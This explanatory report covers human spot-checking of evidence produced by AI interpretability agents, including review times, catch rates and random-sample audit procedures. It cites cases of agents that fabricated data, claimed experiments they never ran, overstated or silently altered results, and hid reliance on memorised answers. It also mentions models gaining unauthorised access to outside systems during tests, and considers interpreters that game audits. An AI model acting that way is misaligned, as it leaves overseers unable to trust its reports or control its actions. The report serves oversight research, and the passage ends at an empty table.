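# Human Spot-Checking of AI-Produced Interpretability Evidence

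## What an AI interpreter hands over and what a reviewer must check

When one AI system studies the inner workings of another and writes up its findings, people can spot-check the evidence. They pick some of the write-ups, usually at random, repeat the work behind them and judge whether the findings hold. AI agents can now run and write up such experiments faster than people can check them, so anyone who relies on the results needs to know how much assurance a partial check gives.

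The interpreter is the AI agent that studies another model. An evidence packet is one claim by the interpreter, with the code, data and results it offers in support. A spot-check is a full human review of one of these packets. A packet is false if a proper rerun of the work does not support its claim, whether the interpreter made a mistake or meant to mislead.

### What interpretability research looks for

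The developers of a large language model design the training process, and the network learns its abilities through that process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these mechanisms by breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Under the paper's practical standard for success, someone understands a network's decisions if knowing the mechanism lets them predict what the network will do, or change it on purpose. Guessing the mechanism from the outside is risky because a network may not solve a problem the way a person would. Researchers who took apart a small model that could do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found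 that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which is not how people usually add.

A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and each layer computes new activations from the previous layer's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept a person can interpret, such as "this text is in Spanish". Researchers look at directions rather than single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

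A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out one task. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and researchers have traced the heads that produce this answer.

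Two experiments supply most of the evidence for a circuit. In an ablation, the experimenter disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and looks at what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. This takes three runs of the model: one on the original sentence, one on a variant in which Mary gives the drink, and one on the original again with the component's output from the variant substituted in. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If patching one head's output moves the model a long way from "Mary" towards "John", that head matters to the choice.

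The details of these procedures affect the findings. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one kind of ablation and argues that the kind chosen partly determines which circuit appears best. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the interpreter ablated a head, not just that it did.

### From labels to experiments

People used to do all of this by hand. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, says the shift to using language models as interpreters began in 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. An agent called MAIA followed in 2024. In the early, one-shot method, a language model saw the pieces of text on which a feature was most active and described what they had in common, and that description became the label.

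AI-written feature labels are easy to produce and often poor. Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed the first 50 labels that Delphi, a widely used tool, produced for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input text when the feature was apparently about the word the model would produce next, three were hard to read, and two were wrong. One of the two wrong labels described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responded to tokens ending in the letter u.

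Newer systems test their own hypotheses. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, runs them all, scores its hypothesis on seven metrics and revises it. In one case it changed a label about technology and troubleshooting to one about informal French. The revised explanation beat the one-shot label for about 64% of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini and for 83% when it used Claude 4 Sonnet, though the second figure comes from only 60 features.

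It is unclear whether this makes the explanations better. Four of those seven metrics are a language model's judgements. Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent, which averaged 81.6% on their automatic scores, against 83.8% for plain Delphi. Their results also suggest that automatic scores are an unreliable substitute for human checking. Explanations by human experts scored only 67.6%, although they were better by the researchers' own criteria, because the scorer did not reliably apply descriptions that contained qualifications.

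Agents have also moved from single features to circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a researcher gives the agent a task, 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. In each round, the agent reads the last results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses its next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. This agent, too, did about as well as a one-shot baseline, but each claim now clearly has more work behind it, so a reviewer has more to follow.

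### The contents of a packet

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard form for research that agents hand over: a plan, a report, the code and data, and a walkthrough of the code. The following packet, which is invented along with its numbers, has roughly that form.

- Claim: three attention heads in the middle layers detect that a request is harmful, and the model refuses because of them.
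- Plan: pair 200 harmful requests with 200 harmless ones of similar wording. Patch the three heads' outputs from each harmless request into the run on its harmful twin. Count the claim as supported if the model's preference for refusing falls by at least half.
- Code: one notebook that loads the model, applies the patches and computes the score, with a short guide to running it.
- Data: the 400 requests and the recorded activations.
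- Result: the logit difference between refusing and complying falls from 4.0 to 1.2, a drop of 70%. Patching three random heads lowers it only to 3.8.
- Write-up: two pages, which conclude that the model refuses because it recognises harm, and that its refusals should therefore extend to kinds of harmful request nobody has tried.

The plan lets a reviewer check whether the code follows it. Bai and colleagues want to catch agents that, without saying so, replace the method they announced with one that gives a better-looking result. Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research with agents, has its agent keep the code, results and text for each experiment in a single notebook. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the alternative, many near-identical scripts with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel", which most reviewers would struggle to sort through.

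### Reading, rerunning and judging the claim

A reviewer's minimum check is to read the report, which is enough to catch a conclusion that contradicts its own evidence. Bai and colleagues found an agent that declared its hypothesis about the Mary-and-John circuit strongly supported, even though the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A circuit that explained the behaviour would retain most of it. In the invented packet, a careful reader would at least question how 200 pairs of requests can support a conclusion about kinds of request that nobody has tried.

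Someone who reads only an AI interpreter's report has to trust that the work was done as described. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Chicago and one of Bai's co-authors, described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed none. A reviewer would have to open the code to discover this. Bai and colleagues estimated how much being able to run the code matters using their own AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent. It agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time on average when it lacked the code or couldn't run it. The restricted versions tended to fail too much work. Human readers may well be too lenient instead, but the experiment did not test them.

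A reviewer reruns a packet by executing its experiment again and comparing the new result with the reported one. In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, an agent studying how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun that followed the stated instructions gave 0.72. The agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so. It was probably not trying to inflate its result, since the rerun gave the better figure, but the reported number still came from a different test than the one in the instructions. Reruns can also fail because files are missing or broken, which shows that evidence is missing but not that the claim is wrong. Among the human-written projects in the same study, one lacked the code for some of its published experiments and another contained a notebook that would not open.

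A reviewer must also check whether the experiment, even if run correctly, supports the claim. Tan gives a crude example in which an agent "validated" its circuit with code that only checked whether the circuit's components appeared in a list of components. That code will run without error and give the same answer every time. The invented packet could have a subtler flaw. If most of its harmful requests mention weapons and most of its harmless ones do not, the three heads might be detecting weapons as a topic rather than harm. All the numbers would reproduce, but they would not support the conclusion about untried kinds of harm. To catch this, a reviewer has to think of the rival explanation and notice that nobody included harmless questions about weapons, such as one from a museum curator.

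Some gaps of this kind are built into the standard method. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider a case where patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Circuit explanations often rely on the assumption that the head would still contribute 0.5 if another head upstream of it changed, but an experimenter who patches one component at a time generally cannot find out whether it would. The size of this gap is easy to compute in an idealised case. Suppose the model's output is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the activity of k components, with straight-line connections between them. The polynomial has (k+1)(k+2)(k+3)/6 free coefficients, and patching the components singly fixes only 1+3k combinations of them. With two components, that is 7 out of 10, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five, it is 16 out of 56, which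 leaves 71.4% undetermined.

The problem is less severe in real models than in the idealised case. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching a single component never missed such interactions completely, although it was usually much less sensitive to them than patching both components at once. They also ran the missing test on one link of the Mary-and-John circuit. The head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the common assumption held there. A reviewer cannot call a packet false because of this problem alone, but can ask whether the interpreter tested the assumption its conclusion needs.

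Experts can disagree at this depth too. Haklay and colleagues re-examined an attention head that human researchers had published as a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. Across 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in 42% of cases. Whether that is enough to justify the name is a matter of judgement. They also found signs that their agent had memorized at least one of the published circuits during training. An AI interpreter that recalls a published circuit can submit a true claim even if its experiments did little to establish it.

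### Why people want a human check

Much of the demand comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil use them. A safety case for an AI model might argue, in part, that the model refuses dangerous requests for reasons that will still apply in unfamiliar situations, which is hard to show with behavioural tests alone. Sharkey and colleagues hope that interpretability can provide "greater assurances" of this sort, and they list monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. If the invented packet went into a safety case unchecked, a finding about weapons vocabulary would be used to support a claim about harm in general.

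The interpreter may be wrong. In Goodfire's experience, agents err towards good news. They have made up data when a bug blocked the real results, described a middling score as "meaningful signal", and accepted a 100% result that came from an error. More recent models still seem to overclaim. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether agents could match a machine-learning technique that people had recently invented. The best attempts reached 15% of its gains. An interpreter might also mislead on purpose, which changes what a sample can prove.

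There is some case for having machines check interpretability evidence, since human judgement may be the weak link. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report AI agents whose best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work. But they deliberately picked problems where a public benchmark decides whether a fix works, and they cite the argument that automation is more dangerous where flawed human judgement would let errors through. Interpretability mostly carries this greater risk, because no benchmark can settle what a newly found attention head is for. Tan thinks the field will not advance unless evaluation is automated to some extent, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the automated evaluator. Until somebody does, trust in machine checkers has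 to start from packets that people have checked themselves.

### The bottleneck, and a worked example

Tan's main point in the talk, published in November 2025, was that the bottleneck had shifted that year from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents' work. Goodfire came to the same view from using agents daily. It calls human verification "the main bottleneck" to scaling up and uses "validation debt" to describe the unread results that pile up. It considers this debt shallow because an unreviewed experiment does not block related work. That seems right for exploratory research, but it is less reassuring when a safety case depends on the unread results.

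Suppose a developer's interpreter submits 10,000 evidence packets every quarter. The developer could afford that many. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 for each feature their agent explained, so 10,000 explanations at those prices would cost $3,900 to $17,000. A packet containing a full circuit experiment would presumably cost more.

On the other side the developer has five reviewers, who each give 20 hours a week to checking for the 13 weeks of the quarter. The review budget is therefore 5 × 20 × 13 = 1,300 hours. Spread evenly, that is 0.13 hours a packet, or just under eight minutes, which might do for reading a two-page write-up. If the reviewers instead check fewer packets properly, at t hours each, the share they get through, known as coverage and written q, is

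q = 1,300 / (10,000 × t) = 0.13 / t.

If reviewers spent one hour on each packet, they would cover 13% of the packets. The human judges in Bai and colleagues' study needed more than two hours.

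## How much of the evidence a person can rerun and understand

### The time a full check takes

The two-hour figure comes from an experiment that Bai and colleagues ran to see how well their AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent, agrees with people. They assembled 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability, 20 of them produced by an AI agent. Ten of the agent's outputs were attempts to replicate a published result, and ten were answers to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write an exact number of words. The remaining ten outputs were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

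Three experts divided the outputs, with one expert checking each, and used the same checklists and instructions as MechEvalAgent. Every checklist item was a yes-or-no question. For some, the expert judged whether the conclusions matched the recorded results and whether the effect was big enough to matter. For others, the expert had to run the code, rebuild the experiment from the plan and see whether the new numbers came within 5% of the reported ones. For the rest, the expert checked whether the finding also held on another model or on new data, and a single working example was enough for a pass.

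On average, an expert took 1.0 hour per replication, 2.3 hours per open-ended project and 3.35 hours per human-written repository, or 2.2 hours per output overall. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-written work and about an hour for the human-written repositories.

The replications were quick to check because they had well-defined experiments and little code. In an open-ended project, the expert first had to work out what the agent had proposed and how it had tested the idea. Nobody has published the answers for a new model, so an interpreter that studies one will mostly submit open-ended work, which takes longer to check.

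All three experts co-wrote the paper, so they knew the checklists well, and a hired reviewer would probably be slower. But each output was a whole project, while an evidence packet contains one claim. The 2.2 hours could therefore be too high or too low for a packet, though it does measure people doing roughly the right job. Each output had only one human reviewer, so the experiment cannot show how often two experts would reach the same verdict. Tan acknowledges that human reviewers may disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

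### How much the experts caught

The experts recorded 87 failures on the checklists. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and missed 20. It also found 51 failures that the experts had not recorded.

People missed the largest share of failures where checking took the most work. Only MechEvalAgent reported 22.6% of the failures in coherence, which covers the fit between plan, results and conclusions, and 55.3% of those in reproducibility. For example, in the acronym project, the agent scored only the first 20 examples without reporting it, and the expert reviewer recorded no problem with the result. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, the expert wrote that the justification was insufficient. MechEvalAgent explained that disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, so the circuit could hardly be as important as the agent claimed.

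The experts also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. One noticed that a score of +0.13, which an agent had presented as a neuron's average across several multilingual tasks, came from the translation task alone. The experts made mistakes too. One criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without giving a reason, but the code switched only after the first model failed to load.

It would be hard to save time by skipping the execution, given how far MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts fell without it.

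Bai and colleagues do not estimate the experts' catch rate, s, but their counts allow a rough calculation. Treat the failures that MechEvalAgent reported as a test set. There are 67 + 51 = 118 of them, and the experts caught 67:

s ≈ 67 / (67 + 51) ≈ 0.57.

Ecologists reason the same way when they mark some of the fish in a lake and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and here they probably were not. People and agents will tend to find the same easy problems, such as a notebook that will not open, so 57% is too high for the harder problems.

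The calculation also assumes that all 51 extra failures were real. Any spurious ones would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, making the experts' catch rate look too low. If half were spurious, the rate would be about 72%. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each output and counted a failure if any run reported it. Some of the disagreement was about the wording of the checklists. MechEvalAgent often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts did not, and the two agreed on that item only 30–40% of the time. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were judging their own system. The number of extra failures is also unclear. Averages in the paper's appendix add up to 4.57 agent-only issues per project, or about 137 in all, and if that count is right, the experts' catch rate would be only 33%.

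Finally, the calculation uses the discovery rate for individual issues as the catch rate for false packets. Many of the issues would not make a claim false. For example, all 20 AI-written projects failed the item on statistical uncertainty, but a result can be correct without error bars. A false packet may also have several flaws, any one of which could alert the reviewer. If it had two, each with an independent 57% chance of discovery, the reviewer would notice at least one about 82% of the time. So 57% is a usable working value for s, but the experiment is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

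### Following the agent's work, or testing it

Haklay and colleagues recorded 6,382 tool calls while their agent explained the components of six published circuits, an average of 14.2 calls per component. If a reviewer needs one minute to read each call and its result, one component takes about 14 minutes, and a circuit of 27 attention heads, the size of one in the study, takes more than six hours. A reviewer with two hours would do better to pick the most important claim and test it directly.

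The attention head's doubtful "previous-token" label came from earlier research on the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Haklay and colleagues' agent examined the head and did not consistently find the pattern, so the researchers ran the wider test that gave the 42% figure. A rerun using only the original prompts might have missed the problem, because a head can behave differently on a narrow set of sentences than on ordinary text.

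The number of examples also matters. If each of the 150 passages counts as one case, the margin of error on the 42% is about 8 percentage points either way, so the head very probably does not favour the previous token most of the time. The agent receives 20 prompts at the start. With that many examples, the margin would be about 22 points, and the label might still be right. Once the code works, running another 130 examples takes the reviewer very little extra effort.

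The agent also disagreed with published work on a larger circuit, which lets a Llama model keep track of which object is in which box. The published work described a large group of the circuit's heads as "value fetchers", which retrieve the right object. Both the agent and the simpler one-shot system found several heads in the group that did not consistently do this. A reviewer therefore cannot always judge whether a packet is correct by looking up what human experts concluded.

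The interpreter, too, may have relied on the published answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, without giving it any experiments. It listed the heads by layer and number and explained what each one does. Yet during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so someone reading the write-up would have had few clues that it might be recalling the answer.

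The researchers found a way to test for this by corrupting the evidence. They gave the agent a mixture of real and shuffled results,

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result,

and raised α in steps from 0 to 1. If the agent were simply reciting the published circuit, its accuracy should have stayed much the same throughout. It fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence to a large extent. Below that level the noise made little difference, perhaps because the agent could still make out the pattern and perhaps because it remembered the answer. A reviewer who can rerun the interpreter itself could borrow this test. If shuffled data lead it to the same conclusion, the experiments in the packet are not what supports the claim.

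Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no human judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers separately swap the weights that decide where a head looks (KQ) and the weights that decide what information it passes on (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is then

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ [D_KQ(h₁, h₂) + D_OV(h₁, h₂)],

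where each D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is zero if the swap changes nothing. A good grouping puts heads that are close together into the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings of five circuits scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published human groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

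The researchers call this a proof of concept, which seems fair, since even the human groupings score barely above zero on one of the circuits. The measure also has a limit, in that it tests only whether heads belong together. An agent can group heads correctly but describe their job wrongly, so someone still has to check the description.

### Reading a circuit

Some packets will depend on an attribution graph, a map of the steps a model took to produce one word. Most of its nodes are features that were active on the prompt, and its edges show how strongly one node influenced another. For example, when a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph may show features for Texas feeding into features for Austin.

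Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of edges. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers prune each graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. When Anthropic published the method in March 2025, its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuit behind a prompt of tens of words.

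More recent figures are slightly lower. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, says an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt, a figure from the podcast of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give one to two hours, a figure from the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Neither figure comes from a new timed experiment, so they are weak evidence that people have become faster at tracing circuits.

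The slow step is sorting the features into a few readable groups, such as "Texas" or "say a capital city". Patel and colleagues had a language model do this for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on a large one. Its groups scored as high on automatic measures of interpretability as groups made by people. In 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state. On arithmetic, though, its labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

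A reviewer who accepts such labels can read the graph much faster but checks less of it. In the arithmetic case, the reviewer would see a tidy diagram with the mechanism missing. To verify a label, the reviewer has to open the features in the group and look at the text that activates them, which is part of the work the automation was meant to save. Patel and colleagues also used a language model to pick ten of 1,000 graphs for a person to look at, and two of the ten were interesting. Automated evaluators could similarly serve as a first filter, although finding interesting graphs is a different task from finding false ones.

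To rerun the packet and confirm the claim, a reviewer has to read the graph correctly and also test it on the original model. To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues replace parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute. On an 18-layer test model, their largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. They add a correction for each prompt so that the outputs match exactly, but the corrected version may still compute its answer differently. They therefore return to the original model, strengthen or suppress the features in question, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

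### Checks of an hour or less

Reviewers could get through more packets by spending less time on each. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review, in one hour, an AI agent's research on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers generated a paper from the agent's records and planted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Four reviewers who had the paper and the code reported 21 problems between them, only one of which matched a planted error. Another four, who also had the full research record and an AI agent to search it, reported 33 problems between them, 14 of which matched planted errors.

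The reviewers without help found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while those with help found 3.5. At least one reviewer with help must have found four or more, so the paper contained at least four planted errors, and the unaided reviewers caught at most about 6% of them on average. Some of their other 20 findings may have been real problems that nobody planted. The sample was tiny, at eight people, and the subject was not interpretability. But these reviewers had the code, and an hour was apparently too short for them to make much use of it.

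Shorter checks can work better when the task is easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants supervised or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out web tasks and shows a record of its steps.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in whenever they liked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake, which it made six times, was to estimate a child's price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

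In the second study, participants judged finished work using one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. Perhaps more usefully, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An interpretability packet with a sensible plan and a clear notebook could mislead a reviewer in the same way, since any step of a sensible plan can still contain an error.

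For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary one, with a soft limit of five minutes per task. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new interface helped participants find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

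The 54% catch rate in about four minutes is hardly comparable with the much weaker result of the one-hour reviews, because the tasks were so different. The participants had a browser, and many of them did the task again. Few people could redo a patching experiment in four minutes, and for many, loading the model alone would take longer than that. The finding on confidence is more likely to apply to reviews of interpretability evidence. A better layout for evidence packets might make reviewers quicker and more certain without helping them catch more errors.

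### How many packets 1,300 hours will cover

Given these times, the coverage formula, q = 0.13 / t, gives the share of packets that reviewers can check. At an average of 2.2 hours per packet, the developer's reviewers can check 1,300 / 2.2 ≈ 590 of the 10,000 packets, or 5.9%. They never open the other 9,410, so what the 590 checks prove about those depends on how the developer picks the sample. Other depths of review give the following numbers.

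| Depth of check | Hours per packet | Packets per quarter | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read of the write-up | 0.13 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Rerun of a well-defined experiment | 1.0 | 1,300 | 13% |
| Average for the AI-written outputs | 1.65 | 788 | 7.9% |
| Average for all 30 outputs | 2.2 | 590 | 5.9% |
| Average for human-written repositories | 3.35 | 388 | 3.9% |
| One full working day | 8 | 162 | 1.6% |

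The 1.65 hours is the average of Bai and colleagues' times for replications and open-ended projects. It is arguably the fairer comparison, because an AI interpreter would not submit human-written repositories. But those times come from people who helped design the checklists, so 2.2 hours allows some extra time for reviewers who did not. All these figures assume that reviewers spend every budgeted hour on checking and are as attentive in week 13 as in week 1.

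Higher coverage helps only if the reviewers still catch the errors. They can expect to find a share of all false packets equal to coverage times catch rate, q × s. With 2.2-hour checks and the rough 57% estimate, this is 0.059 × 0.57, or about 3.4%. If 500 of the 10,000 packets were false, the reviewers would check about 30 of them and recognise about 17 as false.

One-hour checks would cover 13% of the packets and so include 65 of the 500. Reviewers would need to catch about 26% of these to find 17. If they caught 6% or less, like the unaided reviewers in Queen and colleagues' experiment, they would find four at most. The two catch rates come from different kinds of error, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how a developer could more than double its coverage and find fewer false packets.

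The deeper checks in the table cover fewer packets. With a full day per packet, reviewers would check 162 packets and encounter only about eight of the 500 false ones. Even if they recognised all eight, they would catch fewer than the 17 expected from 2.2-hour checks. A day-long review makes more sense for a packet that matters a great deal on its own than as the standard for a random sample.

In practice, packets will differ in difficulty. Suppose 8,000 of them are feature labels that a reviewer can check in five minutes, and 2,000 are circuit claims that take 2.2 hours. If reviewers choose packets at random, each takes about half an hour on average, and they can check around 2,560, or 26% of the total. That is well above 5.9%, but only about 510 of the checked packets would be circuit claims, and those would take 87% of the reviewers' time.

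## Drawing a random sample and what a clean one proves

If the developer's reviewers draw their 590 packets at random, they can work out how many of the other 9,410 might be false. Picking the packets that look interesting, or letting the interpreter pick, would tell them little about the ones they didn't check.

### Listing, freezing, drawing and reviewing

In a random spot-check, the developer first lists every packet and freezes the list and the contents. It then draws a sample that the interpreter cannot predict, reviews everything in the sample, and decides what to do by a rule it wrote down at the start. Election officials use much the same procedure to check vote-counting machines. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes how officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the machines named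 the right winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

Election auditors draw their sample from a list called the ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each box or batch contains. Officials check that the manifest's total matches the total in the results. If a ballot is missing from the manifest, nobody can draw it, however large the sample.

Something similar happened at Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. They had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the agent's search missed a set containing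 a fourth incident. No sample of the 141,000, however large, could have included that incident. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

An interpreter that lists its own packets could leave some out, especially those from experiments it abandoned. The developer can check the list against a record the interpreter does not write, such as the job log of the computers it uses.

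Next, the developer freezes the packets by computing a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes to let a customer check whether a cloud company trained a model as agreed. The company sends the customer hashes of the intermediate results during training. Afterwards the customer chooses which blocks of the computation to verify, so the company doesn't know the choice in advance. The company cannot rewrite a block to suit the audit, because the new version would not match the hash already sent.

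Suppose the developer skipped this step and 500 of the 10,000 packets were false. The sample would contain about 30 of them. If the interpreter learned which packets the reviewers had drawn and corrected those 30 before anyone opened them, the sample would look perfect while 470 false packets remained. Even an honest interpreter might do this, since an agent that keeps improving its work might reasonably start with the packets people are about to read. Lindeman and Stark warn that an election audit "might be mere theater" if officials cannot show that the ballots are intact.

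The draw happens only then. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, the four people present each contributed two digits to a seed, and a public number generator turned the seed into 198 numbers between 1 and 7,120, the number of ballots. Orange County's page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives a 20-digit seed that many people, including members of the public, produced by rolling ten-sided dice. Anyone with the seed, the generator and the manifest can reproduce the sample and confirm that officials did not tamper with it.

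A developer could copy this procedure almost exactly. Physical dice have an extra advantage when the interpreter is a program that may have access to the machine that would otherwise make the draw. People would need to freeze the packets before rolling the dice, because otherwise an interpreter that saw the seed could work out which 590 packets to be careful with.

The reviewers should agree on what counts as a false packet before they open any, and they need a rule for packets that will not run. If 20 of the 590 have missing files and the reviewers replace them with 20 others, the sample represents only packets that run. At that rate, about 340 packets in the whole pile have missing files, and the sample would not cover any of them. The cautious rule is to count a packet as a failure if the interpreter cannot supply a working version that matches the frozen one.

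Reviewers also have to check the whole sample. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors who sort the sampled ballots by precinct, to save walking back and forth, must check them all before deciding whether to stop. Otherwise, the precincts checked first will count for too much. Reviewers would bias the result similarly if they started with the short, tidy packets and ran out of time before the difficult ones.

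### When the reviewed party chooses the examples

In outside reviews of AI companies, the company usually decides what the reviewers see, and then what the public sees. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

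The reviewers still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the missing examples changed their view of one of the safeguards behind that conclusion. A reader of the public version could not have made that correction.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had more access but the same difficulty at publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to keep confidential information from other AI developers. That reason is understandable, but evidence selected honestly can still be unrepresentative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

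Neither review was a random sample, and METR did not present them as such. A reader can use a formula to estimate what the unread examples contain if the ones they read were drawn at random, but not if a company selected them.

### The chance of finding at least one false packet

Let p be the false-packet rate, the share of all packets that are false. A packet drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n packets in a row are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one false packet is

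1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 of the 10,000 packets are false, p is 0.01, and the chance that 590 checks include at least one false packet is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹⁰, or 99.7%.

This formula is exact if reviewers return each packet to the pile before drawing the next. If they set it aside instead, every sound packet they remove leaves the rest with a slightly higher share of false ones. For a pile of N packets, D of them false, the exact probability is then

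1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction compares the number of samples that avoid every false packet with the number of all possible samples. This is the hypergeometric version, and it raises the 99.7% to 99.8%.

The correction is small because the sample is only 5.9% of the pile. It would be large if the interpreter had submitted 600 packets, one of them false. The reviewers' 590 checks would then include the false packet with probability 590/600, or 98.3%, but the simpler formula would give 63%.

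Both formulas assume that a reviewer who opens a false packet always recognises it. With a catch rate of s, each check exposes a false packet with probability p × s, and the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

In the finite pile, each false packet enters the sample with probability q, the coverage, and a reviewer who opens it recognises it with probability s, the catch rate. The chance of finding at least one of D false packets is therefore close to 1 − (1 − qs)ᴰ. The probabilities below use q = 0.059 and the rough estimate of 57% for s.

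| False packets among 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one, perfect reviewers | Chance at a 57% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
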